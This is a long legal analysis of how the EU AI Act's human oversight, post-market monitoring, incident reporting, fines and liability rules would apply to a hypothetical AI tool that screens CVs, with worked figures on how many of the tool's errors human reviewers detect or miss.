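The firm would also have to adapt its usability tests, which often examine whether people can operate a device that is working properly. An overseer's hardest task is to notice when the system is wrong, so a maker of AI software for reading scans would have to add scans that the software has misread. This is a modest addition for a company that already recruits radiologists and records what they do. Under Articles 8 and 9, it can include the new checks in the testing and risk management that medical device law already requires.

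## What each reading demands in monitoring after sale

After a high-risk system is sold, Article 72 requires its provider to "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The data must let the provider evaluate the system's "continuous compliance" with Articles 8 to 15, which include Article 14 (European Commission, *Article 72*, online copy of the current text). The monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks.

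Providers have plenty to monitor under Article 72 on any reading of Article 14. Features can break, for instance when an update removes a warning from one language version, and Article 72 also covers accuracy and cybersecurity, which change over time. A supporter of the performance test therefore can't rely on the argument that an override button doesn't wear out, so there would be little to evaluate if Article 14 were only about features. That supporter could also cite Recital 71, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), which treats information on how systems perform over their lifetime as essential for verifying compliance. On any reading, Article 72 doesn't allow a provider to collect nothing about oversight after the sale.

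### A voluntary template

The provider must base its monitoring on a written plan, which belongs in the technical file. The original *Article 72* required the Commission to adopt a template and a list of elements for these plans by 2 February 2026, in an implementing act that would have bound providers. The 2026 amendment replaced the act with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before Article 14 applies to hiring tools.

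Recital 41 of the amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), describes the new template as voluntary, citing the flexibility this gives providers to tailor monitoring to their own organisation. The template can therefore only encourage providers to measure missed errors, whereas a binding list could have decided whether they all must.

### What the logs leave out

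Much of the data will come from logs, the automatic records of what a system does. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events relevant to identifying risks and to monitoring by the provider and the deployer. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, including who verified each match. The firm that sells the CV tool must decide whether to log who reviewed a file, how long they spent on it, and whether they opened the CV.

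If the tool recommends rejecting two applicants, one rightly and one wrongly, and the reviewer confirms both, the log will show a recommended and confirmed rejection in each case. An override is visible in the log because the decision differs from the recommendation, but a missed error looks the same as a correct confirmation.

More detailed logs would help a little. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs and errors are not enough for work that people and AI do together. It proposes that logs also record oversight checkpoints and who was responsible for the final decision, and uses a hiring process as an example. Such a log could show the firm that a reviewer confirmed a rejection without opening the CV. But a reviewer who kept the CV open for four minutes may still have missed an error, and the log would not record what the correct decision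 was.

Waiting for complaints is a poor way to find the tool's errors, because the supermarket chain would hear mostly about the less harmful kind. If the tool wrongly invites someone to an interview, the interviewer will probably notice, but a wrongly rejected applicant usually just applies elsewhere.

Software can easily check that the logs exist. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026) describes an automated tool that compares a company's stated retention period with the six-month minimum in Article 19 and flags missing oversight measures. It also checks whether people can disregard, override and reverse an output in the time available, which is close to a design-based test. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that the duty to keep logs is separate from Article 14. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) adds that a record can meet the logging rules as written and still fail to support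 oversight.

### What reaches the provider

The provider depends on deployers for much of what it learns. Article 26(5) requires deployers to base their monitoring on the instructions for use, so the provider can write an audit into those instructions. If the instructions require the chain to recheck a sample of confirmed recommendations every month, rechecking becomes part of the chain's monitoring duty.

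There are exceptions. Banks and other financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance meet the monitoring duty by following those rules. Police forces don't have to share sensitive operational data, so a company that sells them an AI system may learn very little about how officers oversee it.

Data protection law limits what the chain can send. CVs are personal data, and the chain decides why and how to use them, which makes it responsible for them under the GDPR. Even if the firm hosts the files, it needs its own legal basis to use them for its monitoring. Article 72 may provide one, since the GDPR allows processing that is necessary to meet a legal obligation, but the firm may use only as much data as the purpose requires. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists joint guidelines from the Commission and the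 European Data Protection Board on how the two laws interact, which could clarify whether Article 72 is enough.

The law is stricter for sensitive data, such as ethnic origin. Since the 2026 amendment, deployers of high-risk systems may exceptionally use such data to look for bias if no other data will do, but they may not give other parties access to them. If the chain discovered that most of its missed errors affected one ethnic group, it could not send the firm the records behind that finding under this exception, although it could presumably report the finding itself.

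Logs of overrides also reveal how employees work. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that set up logging partly to comply with Article 12. The company's logs identified the client organisation but not the person who checked each result. Identifying that person would have required changes to the login system and might have conflicted with data privacy. Organisation-level logs are enough to calculate the chain's overall override rate, but they would not show whether one gifted reviewer had made all the overrides. Logging a code for each reviewer would show this and be less intrusive than logging names.

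Both the chain and the firm may withhold information to protect trade secrets. The chain may not want the firm to know how many people apply for its jobs or how it selects them, especially if the firm also sells to a rival. The firm may refuse to explain how its tool weighs a career break, as SCHUFA refused to disclose its scoring factors. The chain's auditors could then see that a recommendation was wrong but not why. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, so the contract will determine much of what the two companies share.

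Reporting only counts would avoid many of these problems. Each month, the chain could report the number of recommendations, overrides, files rechecked and errors found, with a category for each error. The firm could calculate a detection rate from these counts without seeing any CVs. To find out why the tool misread a particular career break, however, it would need at least an anonymised extract.

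Deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists a similar duty for providers. If the chain deletes entries after exactly six months and starts its audit then, it will be deleting the first week's entries as the audit begins. It may also have deleted the rejected applicants' CVs, without which nobody can recheck the recommendations. Rechecking about 20 files a week is safer and produces a sample of 500 in 25 weeks.

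### Three monitoring plans

Under the design-based test, the firm would use its plan to track whether the oversight features still work and whether anyone uses them. Each month, a program could reverse a recommended rejection in a test case and confirm that the chain's email system does not send it. The program could also check that the warning appears in every language and count how often reviewers open the display of reasons. A strict assessor would ask for an explanation if nobody had opened the display for months.

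Under the performance test, the firm would repeat its trial whenever a change could affect the result. An update may change the kinds of mistakes the tool makes, so the errors planted in the first trial may no longer be typical. The firm would also need new files, since reviewers may remember the old ones. Because it can't follow every customer's staff changes, it could supply test files for the chain to give new reviewers, and pool the results from all its customers. It should also retest some experienced reviewers, in case their attention has faded.

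Under the outcome-based test, the plan would consist mainly of audits in which the chain rechecks random samples of confirmed and overridden recommendations. Rechecking 20 files a week at two minutes each would take 40 minutes. A much smaller sample would save little time and could easily miss errors. If 4% of confirmed recommendations were wrong, even an audit of 50 would have a 13% chance of finding no errors.

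### The first six months

Suppose the chain's reviewers handle 5,000 recommendations in six months and override 15, or 0.3%. A second team rechecks 500 randomly chosen confirmed recommendations without seeing what the tool recommended, and finds 20 were wrong.

That is 4% of the sample, which suggests about 199 missed errors among the 4,985 confirmed recommendations. Given the sample size, the true number is probably between about 120 and 305. Even if all 15 overrides corrected real errors, the reviewers caught only 15 of about 214 errors, or 7%. If they missed only 120, they caught at most about 11%.

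The auditors can easily check all 15 overrides. Suppose 12 were right and 3 were wrong. The tool then made about 211 errors, of which the reviewers corrected 12 and left about 199. They also added 3, so the total is about 202, nine fewer than the tool made alone. A provider that had promised only that people and AI together would do better than the AI alone could call this a success.

The firm could have suspected a problem before the audit. If its accuracy tests had shown an error rate of 4%, an override rate of 0.3% would mean reviewers were catching at most 7.5% of the errors. And if the firm had assumed in its risk file that reviewers would catch 80%, the audit should have found about four wrong recommendations, not 20.

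The firm passes a lax design-based test because reviewers used the override 15 times, which shows that it works. The firm can then file the audit and leave the chain to consider whether its reviewers have enough training, authority and support. A strict assessor would ask what the 20 errors have in common. If 12 of them are misread career breaks, and reviewers have to open a second screen to see the job dates, the first screen is probably unsuitable and the firm should change it.

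Under the performance test, the audit conflicts sharply with the trial in which reviewers caught 45 of 50 errors. This does not prove a breach, but the firm has to find out what differs. Suppose the log shows that the chain's reviewers spend 20 seconds on each file instead of the recommended two minutes. The firm could repeat the trial at both speeds. If reviewers do well at two minutes but badly at 20 seconds, the chain has to give its reviewers more time, unless 20 seconds is so common among customers that the firm should have planned for it. If they do badly at both speeds, the current version no longer passes and the firm has to fix it.

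A detection rate of about 7% would fail the outcome-based test at any threshold an authority is likely to set, even if the chain caused the whole problem by rushing its reviewers. The firm cannot hire more reviewers for the chain, but it could limit how many files each reviewer can confirm in an hour, or disable the tool for the chain.

### Who has to act

Article 20 of the Act requires a provider that has "reason to consider" that its system does not conform to the Act to immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate, and to inform deployers. Whether the audit triggers this duty depends on the reading of Article 14. Under the outcome-based test, the duty begins when the firm reads the audit, but under a lax checklist the firm has no reason to think that its tool fails to conform.

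Under the performance test, there is a gap between the audit and the repeated trial. The firm should probably act before the trial, because having "reason to consider" that something is wrong requires less than proof. It could warn all its customers about career breaks that week and move the job dates once it knows more.

Article 20 also contains a duty that depends less on the reading of Article 14. If the provider becomes aware that its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must immediately investigate the causes, together with the deployer that reported the risk, and inform the authority. For this purpose, EU product law counts only risks that go beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended use. A firm that accepted errors in 0.8% of recommendations in its risk file would struggle to defend a rate of 4%. It could object that the duty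 seems to apply only where there is non-compliance, since Article 20 requires it to report "the nature of the non-compliance", but staying silent on that basis would be risky.

The chain's own duty to suspend the tool and report the risk applies only if the risk may come from using the tool "in accordance with the instructions". If its reviewers follow the instructions and still miss more than 90% of errors, the chain has to suspend the tool. If they spend 20 seconds per file instead of two minutes, the chain is not following the instructions, and its first task is to give them more time. The log of reviewing times is therefore important evidence for deciding who must act first.

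### When missed errors become a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. The Act defines these to include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Overlooking a driving licence is unfair to the applicant but probably doesn't breach such a law, whereas a tool that keeps rejecting women because it counts maternity leave as a gap in employment may well be discriminating unlawfully.

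The definition covers an incident that "directly or indirectly" leads to the harm, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, so a reviewer's confirmation doesn't obviously break the link between the tool and the harm. The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that link or a reasonable likelihood of it. The latest it can report is 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. This limit falls to ten days for a death and two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement", which could include discrimination against applicants in several countries.

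After reporting an incident, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes. If a firm moved the job dates to the first screen the same afternoon it learned of the discrimination, it might destroy the best evidence of why reviewers had missed it. The firm should save a copy of the old version and tell the authority before it installs the new one.

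Under the 2026 amendment, a provider whose AI system runs on its own company's general-purpose model reports to the Commission's AI Office in most cases. This rule would cover a CV tool that runs on such a model.

The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on reporting by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025). *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page that Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, wrote after the 2026 amendment, still lists it as a draft. According to the bank, the draft explains how to assess causality and when a provider becomes aware of an incident. Both matter for oversight because an audit can reveal hundreds of harmful errors months after they happened.

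The Future of Life Institute's page gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the reporting duty, while Latvijas Banka gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Articles 72 and 73 are in a chapter that the amendment did not postpone, which explains the earlier date. But both articles concern high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the later date is the better guide in practice.

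### Reviewers of platform work and medicines

The Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) is one of two other EU regimes that deal more directly with human review in operation. It covers companies that organise work through an app, such as food delivery services, and Member States had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026. Article 10 requires platforms to oversee the decisions that their automated systems take or support. At least every two years, platforms must evaluate how these decisions affect the people who work through them, and involve those people's representatives in the evaluation.

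Article 10 requires enough staff for effective oversight, with the competence, training and authority to do the job, including authority to override automated decisions. Much of this resembles Article 26 of the AI Act, but the directive also protects overseers from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing their work. This protection addresses a cause of missed errors that an override button can't fix. A reviewer at the supermarket chain may see that a rejection is wrong and confirm it anyway because her manager complains about every reversal.

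The platform's evaluation resembles an outcome-based test in that it concerns the effects of decisions on workers. If it reveals a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions, which may mean changing the system or no longer using it. The directive sets no detection rate, and two years can pass between evaluations. At the rate in the CV example, reviewers would miss about 800 errors in that time.

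Draft Annex 22 to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice, which the Commission published for consultation in July 2025, covers AI used in making medicines. If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a human operator will make the decision, the draft requires it to describe the operator's responsibility as part of the model's intended use, keep records of the human review, and monitor the operator's training and consistent performance as it would for any other manual process. The operator may have to check every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the company has tested the model.

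This is much closer to a performance test than anything in Article 14. A company that relies on a person to make up for a less tested model has to keep checking that the person performs consistently. The draft sets no pass mark either, but medicine makers already know how to test people who look for errors. Annex 1 to the same guide, on sterile medicines, requires staff who inspect containers by eye to requalify at least once a year using samples from the manufacturer's library. The test must account for the worst conditions, such as line speed and fatigue.

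Medicine makers and delivery platforms generally employ or direct their reviewers, so they can monitor them. The firm that sells the CV tool cannot monitor the chain's reviewers, but it could build a similar library from its tool's past mistakes. The chain could then test its reviewers on those files once a year, late in a shift and at their normal pace, and send the firm the scores without names.

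## Proving a breach, and whether provider or deployer answers for it

If reviewers do badly on such a test, or nobody has tested them, a market surveillance authority may want to fine someone. Article 99(4), reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*, lists the breaches that carry a fine. Article 14 is not on the list, so to fine the provider the authority has to rely on Article 16, which obliges providers to ensure that their high-risk systems comply with Articles 8 to 15. The list includes the "obligations of providers pursuant to Article 16". It also includes the deployer's obligations under Article 26, so the authority could fine the software firm, the supermarket chain, or both.

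Large companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, and the 2026 amendment extended this lower limit to slightly larger companies. A small software firm with a turnover of €20 million could therefore be fined at most €600,000.

It is less clear whether the firm must have been at fault. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 101 Fines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, the Commission may fine the makers of those models only if they acted "intentionally or negligently". Article 99 has no such condition and treats intent and negligence only as factors in setting the fine. The GDPR has the same structure, yet in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) the Court of Justice held that a GDPR fine requires an intentional or negligent breach. If the Court reads the AI Act the same way, a firm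 that tested its tool carefully would probably escape a fine even under an outcome-based test. A firm that never checked whether reviewers could use its screen would find it harder to deny negligence.

### Who has to prove what

*Article 21* on artificialintelligenceact.eu requires a provider that receives a reasoned request to give the authority "all the information and documentation necessary to demonstrate the conformity" of its system. Paragraph 2 also requires the provider to give access to any logs it controls. Article 16 separately requires providers to demonstrate conformity on request. A provider that cannot do so has arguably committed a breach that can be fined, even if the authority never shows that reviewers miss errors.

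Under the design-based test, the firm can answer the request with its screenshots and training slides, and the authority then has to find a feature that is missing, broken or unsuitable. Under the performance test, the firm needs trial results, and without them it has not demonstrated conformity. Under the outcome-based test, the dispute is about errors that reviewers missed while the system was in use, and someone has to establish the correct answer in each case. The best evidence is an audit like the chain's, if the deployer has done one.

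The authority could also run its own trial. EU market surveillance law lets officials buy a product under a cover identity and inspect it for evidence of non-compliance. Suppose the authority expects reviewers to catch at least 80% of errors, and plants 14 errors to test them. The firm can prove a rate above 80% with 95% confidence only if the reviewers catch all 14. The authority can prove a rate below 80% with the same confidence only if the reviewers catch 8 or fewer. If they catch between 9 and 13, neither side has proved its case, and whoever bears the burden of proof loses. A larger trial narrows this range as a share of the errors but doesn't remove it. With 50 errors, the firm needs at least 45 catches and the authority needs 34 or fewer.

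Under Article 16, the firm appears to bear the burden of proving that its tool conforms, much as the agency in the Bulgarian data leak case had to prove that its security was appropriate. But a fine is a punishment, and an authority normally has to prove a breach before punishing it. If reviewers caught 11 of 14 errors, the authority would find it easier to defend an order to improve the screen or run a larger trial than a fine.

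The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules for most tools that run on the provider's own general-purpose model. Under the 2026 amendment, it can question staff during an inspection, order a company to keep relevant data, and appoint independent experts. It can also make a company's commitments binding and close the case. The firm might commit to moving the job dates to the first screen and testing reviewers every year. That could help applicants sooner than a long dispute would, but it would not settle what Article 14 requires.

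The Commission has drafted procedural rules for these cases. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings*, from November 2026, broadly supports them but recommends better protection for third parties who give the Commission information. In a case about oversight, they could include the chain's reviewers, who know how fast their manager expected them to work.

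### Proving automation bias

The authority will find a breach harder to prove if it relies on the duty to keep overseers aware of automation bias, because awareness is a state of mind. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that courts can establish states of mind, as they do with criminal intent. But a legal case usually concerns one decision or a few, and one can rarely tell from a single decision that bias influenced it.

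Suppose the tool wrongly recommends rejecting 100 qualified applicants, and reviewers confirm 70 of those rejections. Other reviewers assess the same 100 CVs without the tool and wrongly reject 30. The tool's influence then accounts for about 40 of the 70 wrong rejections, or 57%. But nobody can tell whether a particular applicant is one of the 40 or one of the 30 whom reviewers would have rejected anyway.

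Real figures can be less favourable to a claimant. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance, so any one error was slightly more likely than not to have had another cause.

Experiments can establish such percentages, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect that re-enacting an oversight process after the event would usually cost too much and take too long. That may be too pessimistic for a CV tool, since the 25 reviewers in the firm's trial needed only about 42 hours in total, and a comparison group would double that. Recreating last year's version of the tool and last year's workload would be harder, and the reviewers would know they were being watched.

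Standardised tests for automation bias could make a breach cheaper to prove. But Laux and Ruschemeier warn that psychologists still debate how well the Implicit Association Test, a test for unconscious social bias, predicts behaviour. Automation bias is also mainly a problem of attention, so it would need a different test.

They therefore regard expert testimony as the only viable method for now. An expert could examine what the provider told overseers about automation bias and check the time stamps of their decisions for lapses of attention. Suppose a reviewer spent 90 seconds on each file in the morning and 12 in the afternoon, when she also stopped overriding the tool. The log wouldn't prove why she rejected a particular applicant, but it would be good evidence that she had stopped checking properly.

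The choice of expert could matter if the case reached the Court of Justice. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the court does little fact-finding of its own and relies heavily on the parties' submissions. In past cases involving scientific uncertainty, it has considered the experts' credentials and fields, and whether they worked for public or private institutions. A university psychologist may therefore persuade the court more easily than one employed by the software firm.

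An authority can often avoid this dispute by relying on Article 14(1), which requires that people can effectively oversee the system. If reviewers miss most errors because the job dates are on a second screen, the authority need not classify the cause as automation bias, boredom or ignorance.

### Bias as evidence of a breach

Article 14(4) requires only that overseers "are enabled" to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the bias could itself be evidence of a failure to enable awareness, since the aim of awareness is to reduce bias. Accepting this would make a breach easier to prove, but the objection is that it turns an obligation of means into an obligation of result. The provider would owe an absence of bias.

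The objection succeeds if bias proves the breach conclusively, but not if bias is evidence that the provider can rebut. Courts can infer carelessness from a result even when the duty is only to take care. A surgeon who leaves a swab inside a patient has probably been careless, because careful surgeons seldom do this.

Automation bias is much weaker evidence than the swab because it also occurs with good designs. Suppose reviewers show clear bias with 80% of badly designed tools and 40% of well-designed ones. If an authority initially thinks a tool is equally likely to be badly or well designed, finding bias raises the probability of bad design from 50% to 67%. That would justify an investigation but not a fine.

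A pattern across customers would be more convincing. If reviewers at 11 of the firm's 12 customers overlook the same misreadings of career breaks, despite different workloads and training, the tool is the most likely cause. If only the supermarket's reviewers overlook them, the authority should look first at how the supermarket runs its recruitment office. The firm could defend itself against either finding with a sound trial, because its duty would still be to take suitable steps rather than to guarantee unbiased reviewers.

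### One missed error with two causes

Suppose a qualified applicant has a career break that the tool misreads. The tool is only slightly more confident in rejecting her than in inviting her, but the screen shows "Reject" without indicating the uncertainty. The firm recommends two minutes per file, but the chain allows eight seconds. The reviewer confirms the rejection.

The firm's duties come from Articles 13 and 14. Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, the known circumstances that may lead to risks, and the oversight measures. Article 13 does not expressly require a confidence score for each recommendation. But the firm's tool calculates one, and Article 14(4) requires the firm to enable the reviewer to interpret the output correctly. She will struggle to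 do that if she cannot tell a close call from a clear one. The firm could reply that showing the system's confidence made no significant difference on average in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, but that reply would be stronger if the firm had tested the display on its own screen.

Whether the chain is in breach depends on how the firm worded its instructions for use. Article 26 requires deployers to follow those instructions, so the chain is in breach if they set a minimum of two minutes. If they only suggest two minutes, the chain can cite its freedom under the same article to organise "its own resources and activities". The authority would then have to argue that the "necessary support" for overseers includes enough time to read a CV.

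Laux and Ruschemeier provide another argument against the chain. They think it plausible to read Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that deployers must also enable awareness of automation bias as far as they control its causes, such as workload. The chain may also have little evidence in its defence. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight, but such a chart would only identify the reviewer, not show that she had eight seconds per file.

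A trial could estimate how much the screen and the pace each contributed. Suppose the detection rates for close calls like this one were as follows:

| | Eight seconds per file | Two minutes per file |
|---|---|---|
| Screen hides the tool's doubt | 10% | 35% |
| Screen shows the tool's doubt | 30% | 80% |

An authority could find both companies in breach without proving that either breach caused this particular rejection. The applicant usually has to prove causation to get compensation, and the figures here make that harder.

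Under the actual conditions, reviewers miss 90 of every 100 such errors. If they would still catch under better conditions every error they catch under worse ones, they would have caught 20 of those 90 had the screen shown the tool's uncertainty, 25 had they been allowed two minutes, and 70 with both changes. The firm can say that a better screen alone probably would not have helped this applicant, and the chain can say the same about more time. But she probably would have got an interview if the firm had improved the screen and the chain had allowed more time.

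National laws have various rules for harm with several causes, so a court might reject both excuses. But the AI Act has no formula for dividing the blame. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that it remains unclear how to distinguish a breach of Article 14(4)(b) from one of Article 26(2).

### What an impact assessment adds

*Article 27* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires some deployers to complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, including a description of their oversight, before they first use a system. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The supermarket chain does not have to complete an assessment for its CV tool, but a city council that used the same tool to hire staff would.

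The council would have to describe how long and how often it will use the tool, who this use could affect, and the specific risks to them. When describing the risks, it must take into account the information the provider supplies under Article 13, according to Springlex's copy. If that information doesn't mention that the screen hides close calls, the council's assessment probably won't either.

The council must also explain how it will carry out human oversight and what it will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints. Under the European Commission's *Article 27*, it may in similar cases rely on existing assessments, including the provider's. It must update any details that change.

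The AI Office published a draft questionnaire for fundamental rights impact assessments on 16 November 2026, with a draft explanatory notice that covers, among other things, how the deployer's obligation relates to the provider's. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, comments are open until 15 January 2027, and deployers can test the draft on their own systems. From 2 December 2027, deployers will have to carry out the assessments and send the results to the market surveillance authority.

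If the council wrote "two minutes per file" on this form and then allowed eight seconds, the authority could compare the form with the log. If it wrote "eight seconds", the authority could act before the tool had rejected many people. But the council only has to describe its oversight on the form, not prove that it works. Article 99(4) also omits Article 27 from its list of finable breaches, so the penalty for skipping the assessment will mostly depend on national law.

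### Errors for which nobody answers

Under a lax design-based reading, the applicant's rejection can easily end up being nobody's responsibility. The firm has supplied an override, a display of reasons and a warning, and the chain has assigned a trained reviewer with authority to overrule the tool. If the instructions set no minimum review time, each company can pass its own checklist even though their combined measures catch only 10% of close calls. A strict assessor would close much of this gap by asking whether the screen is suitable and whether the instructions should limit the pace of review.

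The firm would fail the performance test here because reviewers catch only 35% of close calls even at its own recommended speed. Suppose it fixed the screen and passed, with reviewers catching 80% at two minutes. Errors among the other 20% might still be nobody's responsibility, since the firm met its threshold and the chain may have followed every instruction. The same could be true of further errors if the chain worked faster than the trial but broke no clear instruction. The firm can prevent this by making the tested pace a condition of use, unless it can foresee that customers will ignore that condition.

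Under the outcome-based test, the firm answers for the missed error, including the part the chain caused. But neither the authority nor the applicant can rely on an error that nobody has found, and a chain that never rechecks its rejections will find few. An authority could order regular audits only if it first had some reason to suspect the tool.

### Compensation for defective software

Fines under the Act go to public budgets, so someone who wants compensation needs another law. The most important new one is the Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, which makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault and expressly treats software as a product. Member States must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date.

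The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once she has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes one if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the kind of harm she suffered. Bauer notes a further presumption when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, although the claimant must still show that a defect or causal link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

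How Article 14 is read therefore affects civil claims. Suppose an AI system that ranks emergency patients, another Annex III use, gives low priority to a man having a heart attack. A nurse accepts the ranking, and the man suffers lasting injury while he waits. Article 14 aims to protect health and safety, so a breach of it should fall within the presumption.

On a design-based reading, the claimant has to show that an oversight feature was missing or unsuitable. On a performance reading, the most useful evidence may be the results of the provider's trial, which his lawyers can ask to see. If nurses in that trial missed most wrong rankings, or if the provider never ran a trial, he has a strong argument that the system did not comply.

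On a strict outcome-based reading, the nurse's mistake would itself prove a breach, and the court would presume a defect. The provider would come close to insuring patients against every harmful error that hospital staff miss. Lawmakers did not expressly write such a rule, which is a good reason to hesitate before reading Article 14 that way.

The directive also works better when an injury has two causes. If a defective screen and the hospital's understaffing both contributed, the provider cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the hospital, though it may be able to recover part of the money from the hospital under national law. The patient can also prove a defect without a breach of Article 14, by showing that the system was less safe than people are entitled to expect. He would have to do this if the system first went on sale in 2027, before Article 14 applied.

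These rules do not help a rejected job applicant, because the directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used only for professional purposes. According to its preamble, purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to liability. These are the typical harms of AI in hiring and credit scoring, where Article 14 applies most clearly.

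The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some of these claims easier to prove, but according to Bauer the Commission withdrew it from its work programme in February 2025 and plans no successor. An applicant whose driving licence the tool overlooked may have no claim. An applicant who suspects discrimination can sue the chain under EU equality law. If she establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the chain has to prove there was none.

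She would at least know about the tool, because Article 26 requires the chain to tell applicants that it uses one. A national equality body could also help her, since the 2026 amendment lets it obtain the firm's technical documentation through the market surveillance authority if it needs the documentation for its work. If the firm ran a trial, that file may show whether reviewers missed wrongful rejections of women more often than those of men. If the firm relied on a checklist, the file will contain screenshots instead of trial results.
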